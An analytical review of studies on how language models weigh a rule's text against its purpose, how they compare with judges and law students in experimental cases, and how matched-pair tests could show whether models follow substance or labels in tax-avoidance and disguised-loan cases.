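The second experiment used four newer and cheaper models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. Nunes and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question, and sometimes reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". The reversal would have exposed a model that habitually picked high numbers for dog stories. Text and purpose still affected the ratings under every combination. Text always had more weight, between 1.75 and 2.72, compared with 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose. Models may be less consistent on contested legal texts, since Schneider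 and co-authors (2025) found that small changes in a question's format could flip a model's interpretation.

The models' average ratings correlated highly with people's, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.78. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. In one experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people's average ratings for an ordinary, blameless character were 2.41 when neither text nor purpose was violated, 3.06 when only purpose was, 4.06 when only text was and 5.11 when both were. A reader who ignored purpose entirely would produce ratings that correlate with those four averages at about 0.90. The comparison is rough because the 2026 correlations were calculated over individual stories rather than four averages. Still, a model's ratings could correlate highly with people's even if it misjudged most cases where text and purpose conflict, so the separate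 weight the models gave to purpose is better evidence.

The models also varied less from run to run than people varied from one another. Nunes and colleagues had tried to prevent this by tuning each model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation of the ratings for a given kind of story was 1.16 for people, 0.59 for Claude 3 and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Gemini and Llama, at about 0.7, were not reliably different from people. Low variation matters in disputed cases such as *Liberty Global*, because a model that gave the same verdict in all of a hundred runs would not show that the question was close.

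### Hurrying and thinking longer

People give more weight to a rule's purpose and less to its text when they are rushed. In the 2023 research, some participants had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Breaking the rule's text raised the share who found a violation by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Defeating its purpose raised that share by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group. Flanagan and colleagues think the first reaction is a moral one and the delay gives people a chance to suppress it.

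In the third and fourth experiments, Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to the models' prompts. The models replied with a single number, so a reminder of a four-second limit could not reduce their thinking time. A competent model should therefore ignore the reminder, but one that had memorised the published results might imitate them.

The reminders did not change the judgments of GPT-4o or Llama. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro became more likely to condemn people like Derek after a "delay", as humans do, but neither followed the human pattern for people like Bill. The reminders affected all four of the newer, smaller models. After a delay, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash gave purpose less weight, as humans do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave it more.

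Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the first pair gives reason to suspect memorisation. They add that the reactions to time appeared with some prompts but not others, while the effects of text and purpose persisted across prompts. Role-play is another possible explanation, because some prompts told the model that it was a participant in a study, and it may have answered as a hurried person would.

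The fifth experiment tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a user setting that controls how much they reason before answering. More effort made no detectable difference in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS and Sonnet 5 showed what Nunes and colleagues call a purposivist trend, a shift toward the rule's purpose. In Sonnet 5, breaking the rule's text raised the rate of "yes" answers by 79 points at low effort, 76 at medium and 69 at high. GPT-OSS found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low, though the size of the drop depended on the kind of case.

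Reflection pushes people toward the text and, if anything, pushes two of the models away from it. It is doubtful that the models' shift would help with tax shelters. A model's text weight falls if it excuses more guide dogs or condemns more monkeys. Across the five models, extra effort slightly reduced the number of violations found, which suggests that the shift came more from excusing guide dogs than from condemning monkeys.

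### Stated philosophy and actual judgments

In law, textualists give priority to what a rule's words mean, and purposivists to what the rule is for. If a model's stated preference for one approach predicted its decisions, an examiner could just ask the model which it prefers.

Some models wrote out their reasoning in the fifth experiment. Nunes and colleagues examined a small sample of this reasoning and found that it was mostly textualist, even in cases like Bill's, and seldom acknowledged the rule's purpose. Yet the purpose reliably affected those same models' verdicts. Nunes and colleagues also cite earlier findings, one of them from Nunes's own work, that a model's answers about abstract values are sometimes unrelated to its judgments on concrete cases.

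*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, examined whether models understand these philosophies. It used 110 US Supreme Court decisions, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training read all 220 opinions and answered 14 questions about each, including whether it followed the text or the purpose. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then answered the same questions.

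Text versus purpose was one of the five questions on which the annotators agreed most. On those five, two annotators agreed 76% to 81% of the time, and a model agreed with an annotator 75% to 79% of the time. Current models can therefore recognise a purposivist opinion about as consistently as trained humans. This extends the older results on labelling judges' arguments and has the same limit.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models could apply a justice's philosophy. Each model received the facts of a case and a numerical profile of an unnamed justice, built from that justice's earlier opinions, and predicted the justice's vote. Every case appeared once with a justice from the majority and once with a dissenter, so a model without the profile would score exactly 50%. With the profile, the models averaged 62%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71%. The text-versus-purpose score improved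 predictions even when it was the only part of the profile that the models saw.

The same experiment exposed a problem with testing models on famous tax cases. With no profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, while always choosing the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched it 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled how the Court had ruled. A model that rejects Gregory's reorganization may also be only recalling the ruling.

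Zheng and colleagues did not ask the models for their own views, so their results do not show whether a model that calls itself a purposivist decides like one. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the judgments of five models on 56 rules and found that most leaned toward broad readings on average. The leaning varied with the model and the rule, which suggests that a single label such as "purposivist" would fit badly. Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement between models.

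The effect of instructions is still clearer in Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions in which a rule conflicted with a just result. The humans balanced the two. The models, when told to follow the law, largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice they disregarded the law. The legal scholar Eric Posner similarly calls AI a "formalist" in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

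These findings conflict less than they seem to with the purpose weights in the dog stories. Sympathy for a litigant lies outside the rule, whereas the stories state the rule's purpose right after the rule and don't tell the model to apply the law strictly. An anti-abuse standard goes further and makes purpose part of the law. Section 7701(o), for example, requires even a rigid formalist to consider the taxpayer's purpose. The models' obedience could then be an advantage, if someone has given them the right standard.

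### From the restaurant to the tax court

Avoidance cases resemble Bill's, and the models' record on them is inconsistent. When the third experiment asked for a plain yes or no, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 46% to 49% of the cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, and Claude 3 did so in 18% to 24%. Claude 3 also found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the rule's words, so its answers mostly followed the wording. These figures illustrate that a rule's purpose can have a significant effect on a model's answers even when the model is poor at detecting circumvention. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

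The restaurant management also makes the reader's task easier by stating why it banned dogs, whereas the Justices in *Gregory* had to work out the purpose themselves. People, at least, apply a rule differently depending on how visible its purpose is. In the 2021 version of *Moral Appraisals*, Flanagan and colleagues found that people departed from the text most readily when they could infer the purpose from it. They followed the text literally when the character in the story knew the words of the rule but not the reason for it.

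Purpose may not be what moves people in these stories. Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 Irish law students rules with good or bad purposes, such as a speed limit that a king adopts either for road safety or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Defeating the rule's purpose added 2.02 points to the rating when the purpose was good, but only 0.35, which was not distinguishable from zero, when it was bad. In another experiment, characters who broke only the words of a rule received an average rating of 2.60 when they were blameless and 4.37 when they had also behaved badly in some irrelevant way, for instance by carrying the guide dog uncomfortably after an operation.

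All the rules in the 2026 experiments had decent purposes, so a model that had learned to disapprove of nuisances would produce the same ratings as one that had learned to apply purposes. Testing models on tax law would distinguish the two, because many tax provisions, such as depreciation schedules, have purposes that inspire no moral feeling but that courts must still enforce. An easy first check would be to repeat the experiment on models with the selfish king.

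Nothing in the stories is disguised, either. Paula's parrot, for example, is described as a parrot. The restaurant equivalent of Patel's "premiums" would be an ordinary, unruly dog in a service-dog vest, with paperwork identifying it as a service dog. Paula's visit is also a single event, unlike Gregory's plan, so the reader doesn't have to decide which other events to combine with it.

The design also lacks an innocent case that involves planning around the rule, and this gap matters just as much because a model that reacts to signs of planning might raise a false alarm that the test would miss. Josh only takes a friend to lunch, which gives no reason for suspicion. The counterpart of the taxpayer in *Cottage Savings* would be a dog owner who reads the notice, leaves the dog with a neighbour, and says openly that the rule is the only reason. That customer has planned around the rule while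 fully respecting its purpose.

Finally, agreement with the public is the wrong standard for a tax court. Flanagan and colleagues' students gave blameless characters who defeated only a rule's purpose an average rating of 3.14, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical student did not think the monkey's owner had broken the rule. A judge might well agree. But whether she broke the rule is a question about wrongdoing, whereas Gregory only lost a tax benefit. The restaurant case would be comparable if the management offered a discount to tables without dogs, in return for a quiet room, and Paula claimed it while sitting with her parrot.

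## Language models in the place of judges

Judges, not the public, decide tax cases, so they are the better comparison for a model that has to recognise a disguised dividend. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave language models the cases from two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges. Neither case involves tax avoidance, but the results have helped give models a reputation as formalists, who apply the established law and disregard everything else, and a formalist judge might have ruled for Gregory.

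### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a commander of aiding atrocities committed by forces he supported. The legal question was whether his support was criminal only if he specifically directed it at those crimes. Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other half received a ruling that did not, which favoured affirming it.

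The researchers also varied the defendant. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and others about an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. These details had no bearing on the legal issue. Yet the two defendants' affirmance rates differed by 45%, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

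In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Its decisions resembled the students'. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs, while the judges affirmed 40% of the time.

Calling GPT-4o a formalist somewhat overstates how closely it followed precedent, though. It affirmed the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured conviction, and still affirmed in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent favoured reversal, a drop of 22 percentage points. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so GPT-4o was not legally required to follow it, and Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned toward affirming because appeals courts usually do. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have removed some subtler cues about the defendant.

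Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it wrote that the defendant's reconciliation work did not reduce his guilt. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to affirm for every version. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who lets policy and morality influence the outcome. In the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction, it still affirmed every time, and it argued on policy grounds that the existing law was good.

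That last response suggests that telling a model to consider purpose may not fix its literal readings, because the model may discuss purpose at length and still reach the literal result.

The defendant's character changed GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which had it play a legal scholar reviewing the trial court. The paper counts this sympathy effect as a move toward the judges. But as the paper describes the effect, GPT-4o endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often, which is the opposite of what sympathy would predict.

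Newer models mostly fit the same pattern. In 12 of 14 further replications, across several models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent but not to sympathy, even though it read the full documents.

Posner and Saran offer two explanations. The first is that models learn the "official story" of judging. Judges' opinions and civics textbooks describe law as something that judges find and apply, and the judges in this experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons, so a model trained on such texts has little chance to learn what influenced them. The second is that developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) is consistent with this because, according to its full title, models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. But it also casts some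 doubt on the idea that formalism favours tax shelters, because a model that tends not to help people get around rules might also reject Gregory's plan.

Models do not always resist prompting this way. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that outputs on constitutional questions were highly sensitive to prompts and counterarguments. In Katz and Zamir's study, models disregarded the law when told to do justice. GPT-4o's resistance may therefore be specific to Posner and Saran's prompts, or to sympathy for a war criminal.

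### A car accident under a rule and a standard

The second experiment is closer to the subject because it compares a rule with a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. A woman was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

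The experiment varied three things, with two options for each, which makes eight versions (a 2×2×2 design):

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
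- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both friends lived as the correct choice under the standard, because South Dakota's courts had chosen it in similar cases. A decider who follows the law should therefore choose a different state's law when the court is in South Dakota rather than Wyoming, even though the accident is the same.

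Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the original materials word for word, including both sides' arguments and the texts they cited. They ran each version 25 times, for 200 runs. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every run, whereas 52% of the judges did so. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

| Law and facts | Correct answer | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
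|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Rule, accident in Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard, both live in Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard, both live in Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges were right in 10 of 13 cases under the rule (77%) and 22 of 48 under the standard (46%). The overall figure of 52% mostly reflects the standard, because far more judges received it. Giving the two equal weight would raise the judges' score to about 61%. Only 13 judges received the rule, so the difference between rule and standard is uncertain. Klerman and Spamann call it "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more.

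Memorisation probably does not explain GPT-5's score. When Posner and Saran asked it which study the materials came from, it could not identify the study and sometimes attributed the materials to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment did not change its score.

Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right in every run under the standard and wrong in every run under the rule. If it had been tested only on South Dakota law, it would have seemed to apply an open-ended standard perfectly, even though its answer did not depend on which law governed the case.

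All 21 of GPT-4o's errors came under the standard. In each, it chose Nebraska law for two friends who lived in Kansas. Seven of the 21 opinions cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason, but none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned the cap.

### Whether the judges were wrong

The score of 52% counts every departure from the expected answer as an error, which Posner and Saran doubt is fair. South Dakota's standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It lists connections to weigh, including where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment describes a shared home state as only "likely" to have the most significant relationship on damages, and some of the materials let a court consider which state has the better law.

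One judge who chose Kansas law for two Nebraskans noted that they had rented and crashed the car in Kansas and that Parker had received her treatment there. That is a reasonable way to weigh the connections. If the standard permits it, the judge exercised discretion, and the gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it appears.

A second possibility is that judges wanted Parker to be paid in full. In an earlier draft of their paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noticed that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. The cap was the correct outcome for 46% of the judges, but only 31% applied it. Both judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's rule invoked a public policy exception. Judges under the standard didn't need an exception because they could give more weight to a different connection.

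Some of the judges simply made mistakes. Rodgers had moved after the accident, and the standard depends on where people lived when it happened. In 14 of the 26 wrong decisions under the standard, the judge relied on the later address and concluded that the friends had no shared home state. Judges departed from the expected answer in 17 of 23 cases where it meant a cap and in 9 of 25 where it did not. Carelessness alone should have produced errors about equally in both directions, so the difference suggests that the wish to compensate Parker also influenced them. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the researchers' own summary, published by Lutzi (2023), offers a third possible explanation, reporting that judges under the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. That tendency was slight, appearing in 26 of the 48 cases.

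Commentators disagree about what these departures mean for AI judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that human judges' readiness to depart from rules can be a strength, because it avoids results that are unjust or that the public would not accept. They add that GPT-4o decided like law students, so anyone who thinks it a better judge than the professionals must think the same of the students. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton and a co-author wrote that this part of the study "cracked us up". A Washington Post column, quoted in the law school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

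The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because students might well be better than judges at applying an unfamiliar precedent within an hour and still be worse at most of what judges do. The war-crimes judges treated two men differently under the same law according to how likeable the men were, not because precedent produced an unjust rule. Three of the 31 reached a decision that contradicted their own written reasons. Cap aversion is easier to defend as a form of justice, since it applies to sympathetic and unsympathetic plaintiffs alike.

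Others think the argument about outcomes addresses the wrong question. Volokh (2019) proposes judging AI judges by their opinions, and would accept software that regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, even though no human judgment lay behind its opinions. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that a system could accurately predict a good judge's rulings and still lack the kind of rationale that makes a ruling valid. Posner shares some of that worry, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment suggests the same about human judges. Posner still prefers human judges for close calls, arguing that people can then debate the result.

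Avoidance cases call for a somewhat different skill from either kind of departure. A judge who avoids the Kansas cap out of concern for the victim is working against what the Kansas legislature wanted, whereas the Justices in *Gregory* enforced what Congress wanted against a taxpayer who had relied on the statute's wording. GPT-5's failure to depart from the law as the Kansas judge does is therefore not much evidence that it can't do what the Justices did.

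### Standards without a built-in answer

South Dakota's standard came with two local precedents and an official comment that all favoured the same answer. Klerman and Spamann wrote that the standard had arguably "morphed into a rule". GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could find and follow this guidance despite conflicting arguments, which many judges failed to do. But an anti-abuse standard often comes with much less guidance. If the judge who chose Kansas was reasonable, GPT-5's uniformity may also come from wrongly treating a likely answer as one that always applies.

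Other research gives that suspicion some support. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 situations that the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were broadly within the human range but more uniform, and sometimes a model treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to give answers more favourable to the government and to corporations. In a dispute between a tax authority and a company, those two leanings would favour opposite sides. However, the questions included almost no facts, so the study tested what models assume by default, not how they weigh evidence.

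In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each: the court's actual judgment, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on sympathetic or dramatic facts without legal support. The researchers then checked which of the three a model's verdict and sentence came closest to.

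On the 128 test cases, four commercial models gave answers closest to the court's judgment between 84% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 94% (GPT-5.6) of the time. A decider who only matched facts to statutes would have reached the rigid judgment far more often. Of the commercial models' 53 misses, 39 were on the rigid side. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download) made more mistakes and tended to err toward unsupported grounds instead.

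It seems that the newest of these models can weigh circumstances but tend towards formalism when they go wrong. However, the cases were public, so a model may have recognised some of them even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes. The finding also may not extend to new tax shelters, because criminal sentencing gives judges a familiar list of circumstances to weigh, while a new shelter may be unlike anything in the training data.

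### What formalism would mean for an anti-abuse standard

One reading of these experiments is that a formalist model will miss abuse. Advisers design tax shelters to satisfy the written conditions, so a decider who checks only those conditions would probably approve them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models, like ordinary consumers, rate hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. A model that judges this way could recognise that an arrangement is objectionable and still uphold it because the documents are in order.

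History also supports this reading. The first judge to rule against a taxpayer who met a definition but defeated its purpose had no doctrine to follow. A model that only follows existing doctrine might handle a familiar captive-insurance scheme well but fail on a new kind of scheme.

On the other reading, applying an anti-abuse doctrine requires faithfulness to law, because the doctrine is itself law. The best evidence for this reading is that, on identical facts, GPT-5 always applied the law of the place of the accident when the court was in Wyoming and looked to the friends' shared home when it was in South Dakota. If it follows an anti-abuse doctrine as reliably as it followed South Dakota's standard, it would deny Gregory her tax benefit once told that the doctrine applies. It might also be less swayed by a sympathetic taxpayer than a human judge would be.

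The second reading is more convincing for a model that acts as a judge, at least for settled kinds of abuse, but it depends heavily on the model being told about the doctrine. In the accident case, the parties' memoranda set out the governing law and argued about it. A model that screens tax returns has no opposing lawyer to point out the doctrine. Even in court, the whole dispute may be about whether the doctrine applies, as it was in *Liberty Global*.

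### An experiment to separate the readings

A researcher could adapt the 2×2×2 design to tax avoidance. The case would use an invented tax statute, so that the model could not recall a ruling. It would present two arrangements with similar documents and the same openly stated wish to save tax. In the abusive arrangement, a new company receives some shares, does no business and dissolves within a week, while in the genuine one, the new company takes over a working business and keeps running it. Both meet every written condition of the statute. The model would judge each arrangement with and without an anti-abuse doctrine in the file, and the file would contain no precedent close enough to settle the answer.

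| How the model decides | Abusive, no doctrine in file | Abusive, doctrine in file | Genuine, doctrine in file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the written conditions only | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Follows the doctrine once told of it | Allows | Denies | Allows |
| Treats any tax motive as abuse | Allows | Denies | Denies |
| Looks for the purpose unprompted | Denies | Denies | Allows |

Without the genuine arrangement, the test could not distinguish a model that applied the doctrine properly from one that denied every benefit whenever a file mentioned abuse. Similarly, GPT-4.1 would have passed a test on South Dakota law alone.

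Those versions would still have fairly clear answers, so testing open-ended weighing would require harder ones in between. The company might last six months instead of six days, or employ one person, or earn a small profit from outsiders. Tax judges could decide the same cases, and the researcher would compare how quickly the judges and the model become more willing to allow the benefit as the company gains substance. A model that switched from always denying the benefit to always allowing it when the company hired its first employee would be applying a rule instead of a standard, and advisers would soon learn to meet that rule by having the company hire one person.

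## Whether judgments follow substance or labels and wording

Renaming a payment costs nothing, unlike hiring an employee to make a shell company look real. Patel's captives called the money they received "premiums", and a finance company can call a loan a "purchase". A model swayed by such names will misjudge disguised arrangements even if it knows the law perfectly. A matched-pair test can detect this weakness by changing only the labels of a case, which should not change the model's answer, or only its substance, which should.

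### One cash advance, drafted three ways

Suppose the law caps interest on loans at 25% a year but does not cap purchase prices. A finance company gives a shop $50,000 under one of three contracts, and an examiner asks a model whether the cap applies.

- The open loan has the title "Loan Agreement". The shop repays $70,000 at $500 a day for 140 days, which works out at about 185% a year before compounding. It owes the full amount whatever happens to its business, and the owner guarantees the debt personally.
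- The disguised loan has the title "Purchase of Future Receipts". The company "buys" $70,000 of the shop's future takings for $50,000, and the shop "delivers" $500 a day for 140 days. If the takings stop, the shop still owes the rest, and the owner still guarantees it.
- The genuine sale has the same title and vocabulary as the disguised loan. But the shop delivers 10% of its actual takings, which have averaged $5,000 a day, until the company has received $70,000. If the takings halve, the payments halve too. If the shop fails, the company loses whatever it has not yet collected, and the owner owes nothing.

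The cap should apply to both loans but not to the genuine sale. The two loans involve the same payments on the same days, and the same people bear the loss, so only the wording differs. The disguised loan is worded like the genuine sale, but the two differ in who loses money when business is bad.

| Open loan | Disguised loan | Genuine sale | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap applies | Cap applies | No cap | The model follows the risk, which is correct |
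| Cap applies | No cap | No cap | The model follows the title |
| Cap applies | Cap applies | Cap applies | The model treats every cash advance as a loan |
| No cap | No cap | No cap | The model fails to apply the cap at all |
| Cap applies | No cap | Cap applies | The model is probably guessing |

A model guessing at random would answer all three yes-or-no questions correctly one time in eight. The examiner must therefore give the model each contract many times and compare how often it applies the cap. If it did so in 95% of runs for the open loan and 55% for the disguised loan, the change in wording would have lowered the rate by 40 percentage points.

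The test needs all three contracts. Without the genuine sale, a model that treated every cash advance as a loan would pass. Without the open loan, the examiner could not tell whether a model that missed the disguised loan had relied on the contract's title or was unable to apply the cap.

The contracts also have to state who bears the loss. If a contract leaves that unclear, its title is fair evidence of what the parties meant, and a careful judge would give it some weight. The test only makes sense where courts look past labels to substance. If a rule is purely formal, as Jonathan Choi argues some tax provisions are, a model is right to follow the label.

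### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model applies the cap to the open loan but not to the disguised one. The title may have misled it, which would be a substance-over-form failure. But the model's answers may just be unstable, changing even when it is asked twice about the same contract. Or the examiner may have asked "Is this a loan?" about one contract and "Is this a sale?" about the other, and the different wording may have changed the answer.

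Each explanation calls for a different comparison. Repeating the same question measures random instability. Rephrasing the question without changing the contract measures sensitivity to the question's wording. Changing the contract's vocabulary while keeping the question fixed measures deference to labels.

Random variation in a model's answers can easily be mistaken for reliance on labels. A model that departs from its usual answer in 10% of runs will give different answers to the two loans in 18% of comparisons that run each loan once, even if the titles have no effect on its answers.

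The distinction between labels and question wording matters because different people control them. A tax authority that uses a model to detect circumvention writes the question itself and can settle on one phrasing. The taxpayer's advisers write the documents, so the weakness they can exploit is the model's deference to labels.

### Employees, loans and securities

No study appears to have given a language model the same economic arrangement under different labels and compared the answers, at least in employment, lending or securities law, where courts often consider an arrangement's substance rather than just its label. The existing studies ask models to classify cases or explain the law without varying the labels.

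Companies save money by calling workers independent contractors. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) includes a case in which a delivery rider had to register as a business. The expected answer is that the rider was in an employment relationship, based on how the rider actually worked. Under an official notice used in the benchmark, such a relationship exists without a written contract if the worker follows the employer's rules, does paid work that the employer arranges, and contributes to its ordinary business. A model that answers correctly has reached this conclusion despite the registration. But the benchmark doesn't include the same case with ordinary paperwork, so the result can't show whether the registration made the case harder.

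*Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* (Davidov, 2024) argues that AI can already predict fairly accurately whether a court would consider a worker an employee, and therefore proposes that employers be required to seek authorisation before treating someone as a contractor. But accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to whether the AI relies on the contract's label. Most workers who sue over their status presumably have contracts that call them contractors, and a label that hardly varies can't affect accuracy much. Under an authorisation scheme, employers would start drafting contracts with the predictor in mind.

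The test question closest to the disguised loan comes from Islamic law. In a sale with a right of redemption, the seller can recover the property by returning the price, so the "buyer" is in effect a lender holding security. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests whether models can explain why the law treats this sale as a pledge. However, the question includes most of the answer, because it quotes the maxim that intentions and meanings count in contracts rather than words and forms. A model that explains the maxim well might still miss a disguised pledge in a contract that nobody had flagged.

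In American securities law, the main test of substance is the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case. It defines an investment contract as an investment of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profits solely from the efforts of others (Guenther, 2025, *Cryptocurrencies, NFTs, and the Expanding Definition of "Investment Contract"*). To test whether a model follows substance or labels, a matched pair of descriptions could call the same digital token a "membership pass" in one and a "profit share" in the other, with identical rights. Trozze, Davies and Kleinberg instead gave GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, the facts of cryptocurrency cases and asked which laws might have been violated (*Large language models in cryptocurrency securities cases*).

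LegalBench has a task on whether a contract is for goods or services, but Guha and colleagues left out mixed contracts, such as one in which Alice sells Bob a bike and agrees to inflate its tires every week for a month. In the remaining items, the description and the substance agree. The Big Pharma items come closer to separating the two, but they test whether a model responds to a change of substance and not whether it ignores a change of label.

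*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese criminal law, comes closest to testing both. It distinguishes changes that should alter a legal answer from changes that should not, and includes 8,000 pairs of short cases for the first kind. In one pair, a bribery case gains an intermediary and a suspect who surrenders to the authorities, so an extra article of the criminal code applies. After such changes, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of statutes 69% of the time.

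The changes that should not matter were pieces of misleading text added to real cases, such as an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 returned the same statutes with and without the added text in only 6% of pairs. The added text may not explain all of the difference, because the cases in these collections involve about five statutes each, and a model could easily change one of them on a rerun. The reported rates also imply that GPT-5.2 had named exactly the right statutes in only about 2% of these cases before the text was added. Even a cleaner result would mostly concern resistance to false authorities and planted instructions, because the added text leaves the original description of the facts unchanged.

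### The same question twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how consistently models answer the same legal question. They distilled 500 hard questions from real cases, each with the facts and both parties' arguments, and asked models which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes changed sides when asked the identical question again, even with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness.

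All three models have been superseded, and newer ones can be much steadier, as GPT-5 was in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment. But the materials in that experiment favoured one answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose hard questions. The car-accident result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would be equally steady on *Liberty Global*.

It might not be desirable for a model to give the same answer every time on such a case. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry that when models settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, people may stop debating the alternatives. For a matched-pair test, though, the examiner only needs to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

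### Rewording the question

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it, and some judges and scholars have suggested asking a language model. In response, researchers have run several experiments to test whether rephrasing a question changes the model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) recount in *Prompting from the bench* that Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from an earlier paper by Hoffman and Arbel, and found that the answers depended considerably on the phrasing. They also depended on the model and on how the researcher extracted a verdict from its output.

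Purushothama and colleagues used far more scenarios and far fewer phrasings. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each one in nine ways. In a typical dispute, a contractor has insurance for "landscaping" work, installs an in-ground trampoline, and later needs cover for a child's injury. They varied the wording by asking whether the policyholder was covered, whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and by offering the answers as options A and B.

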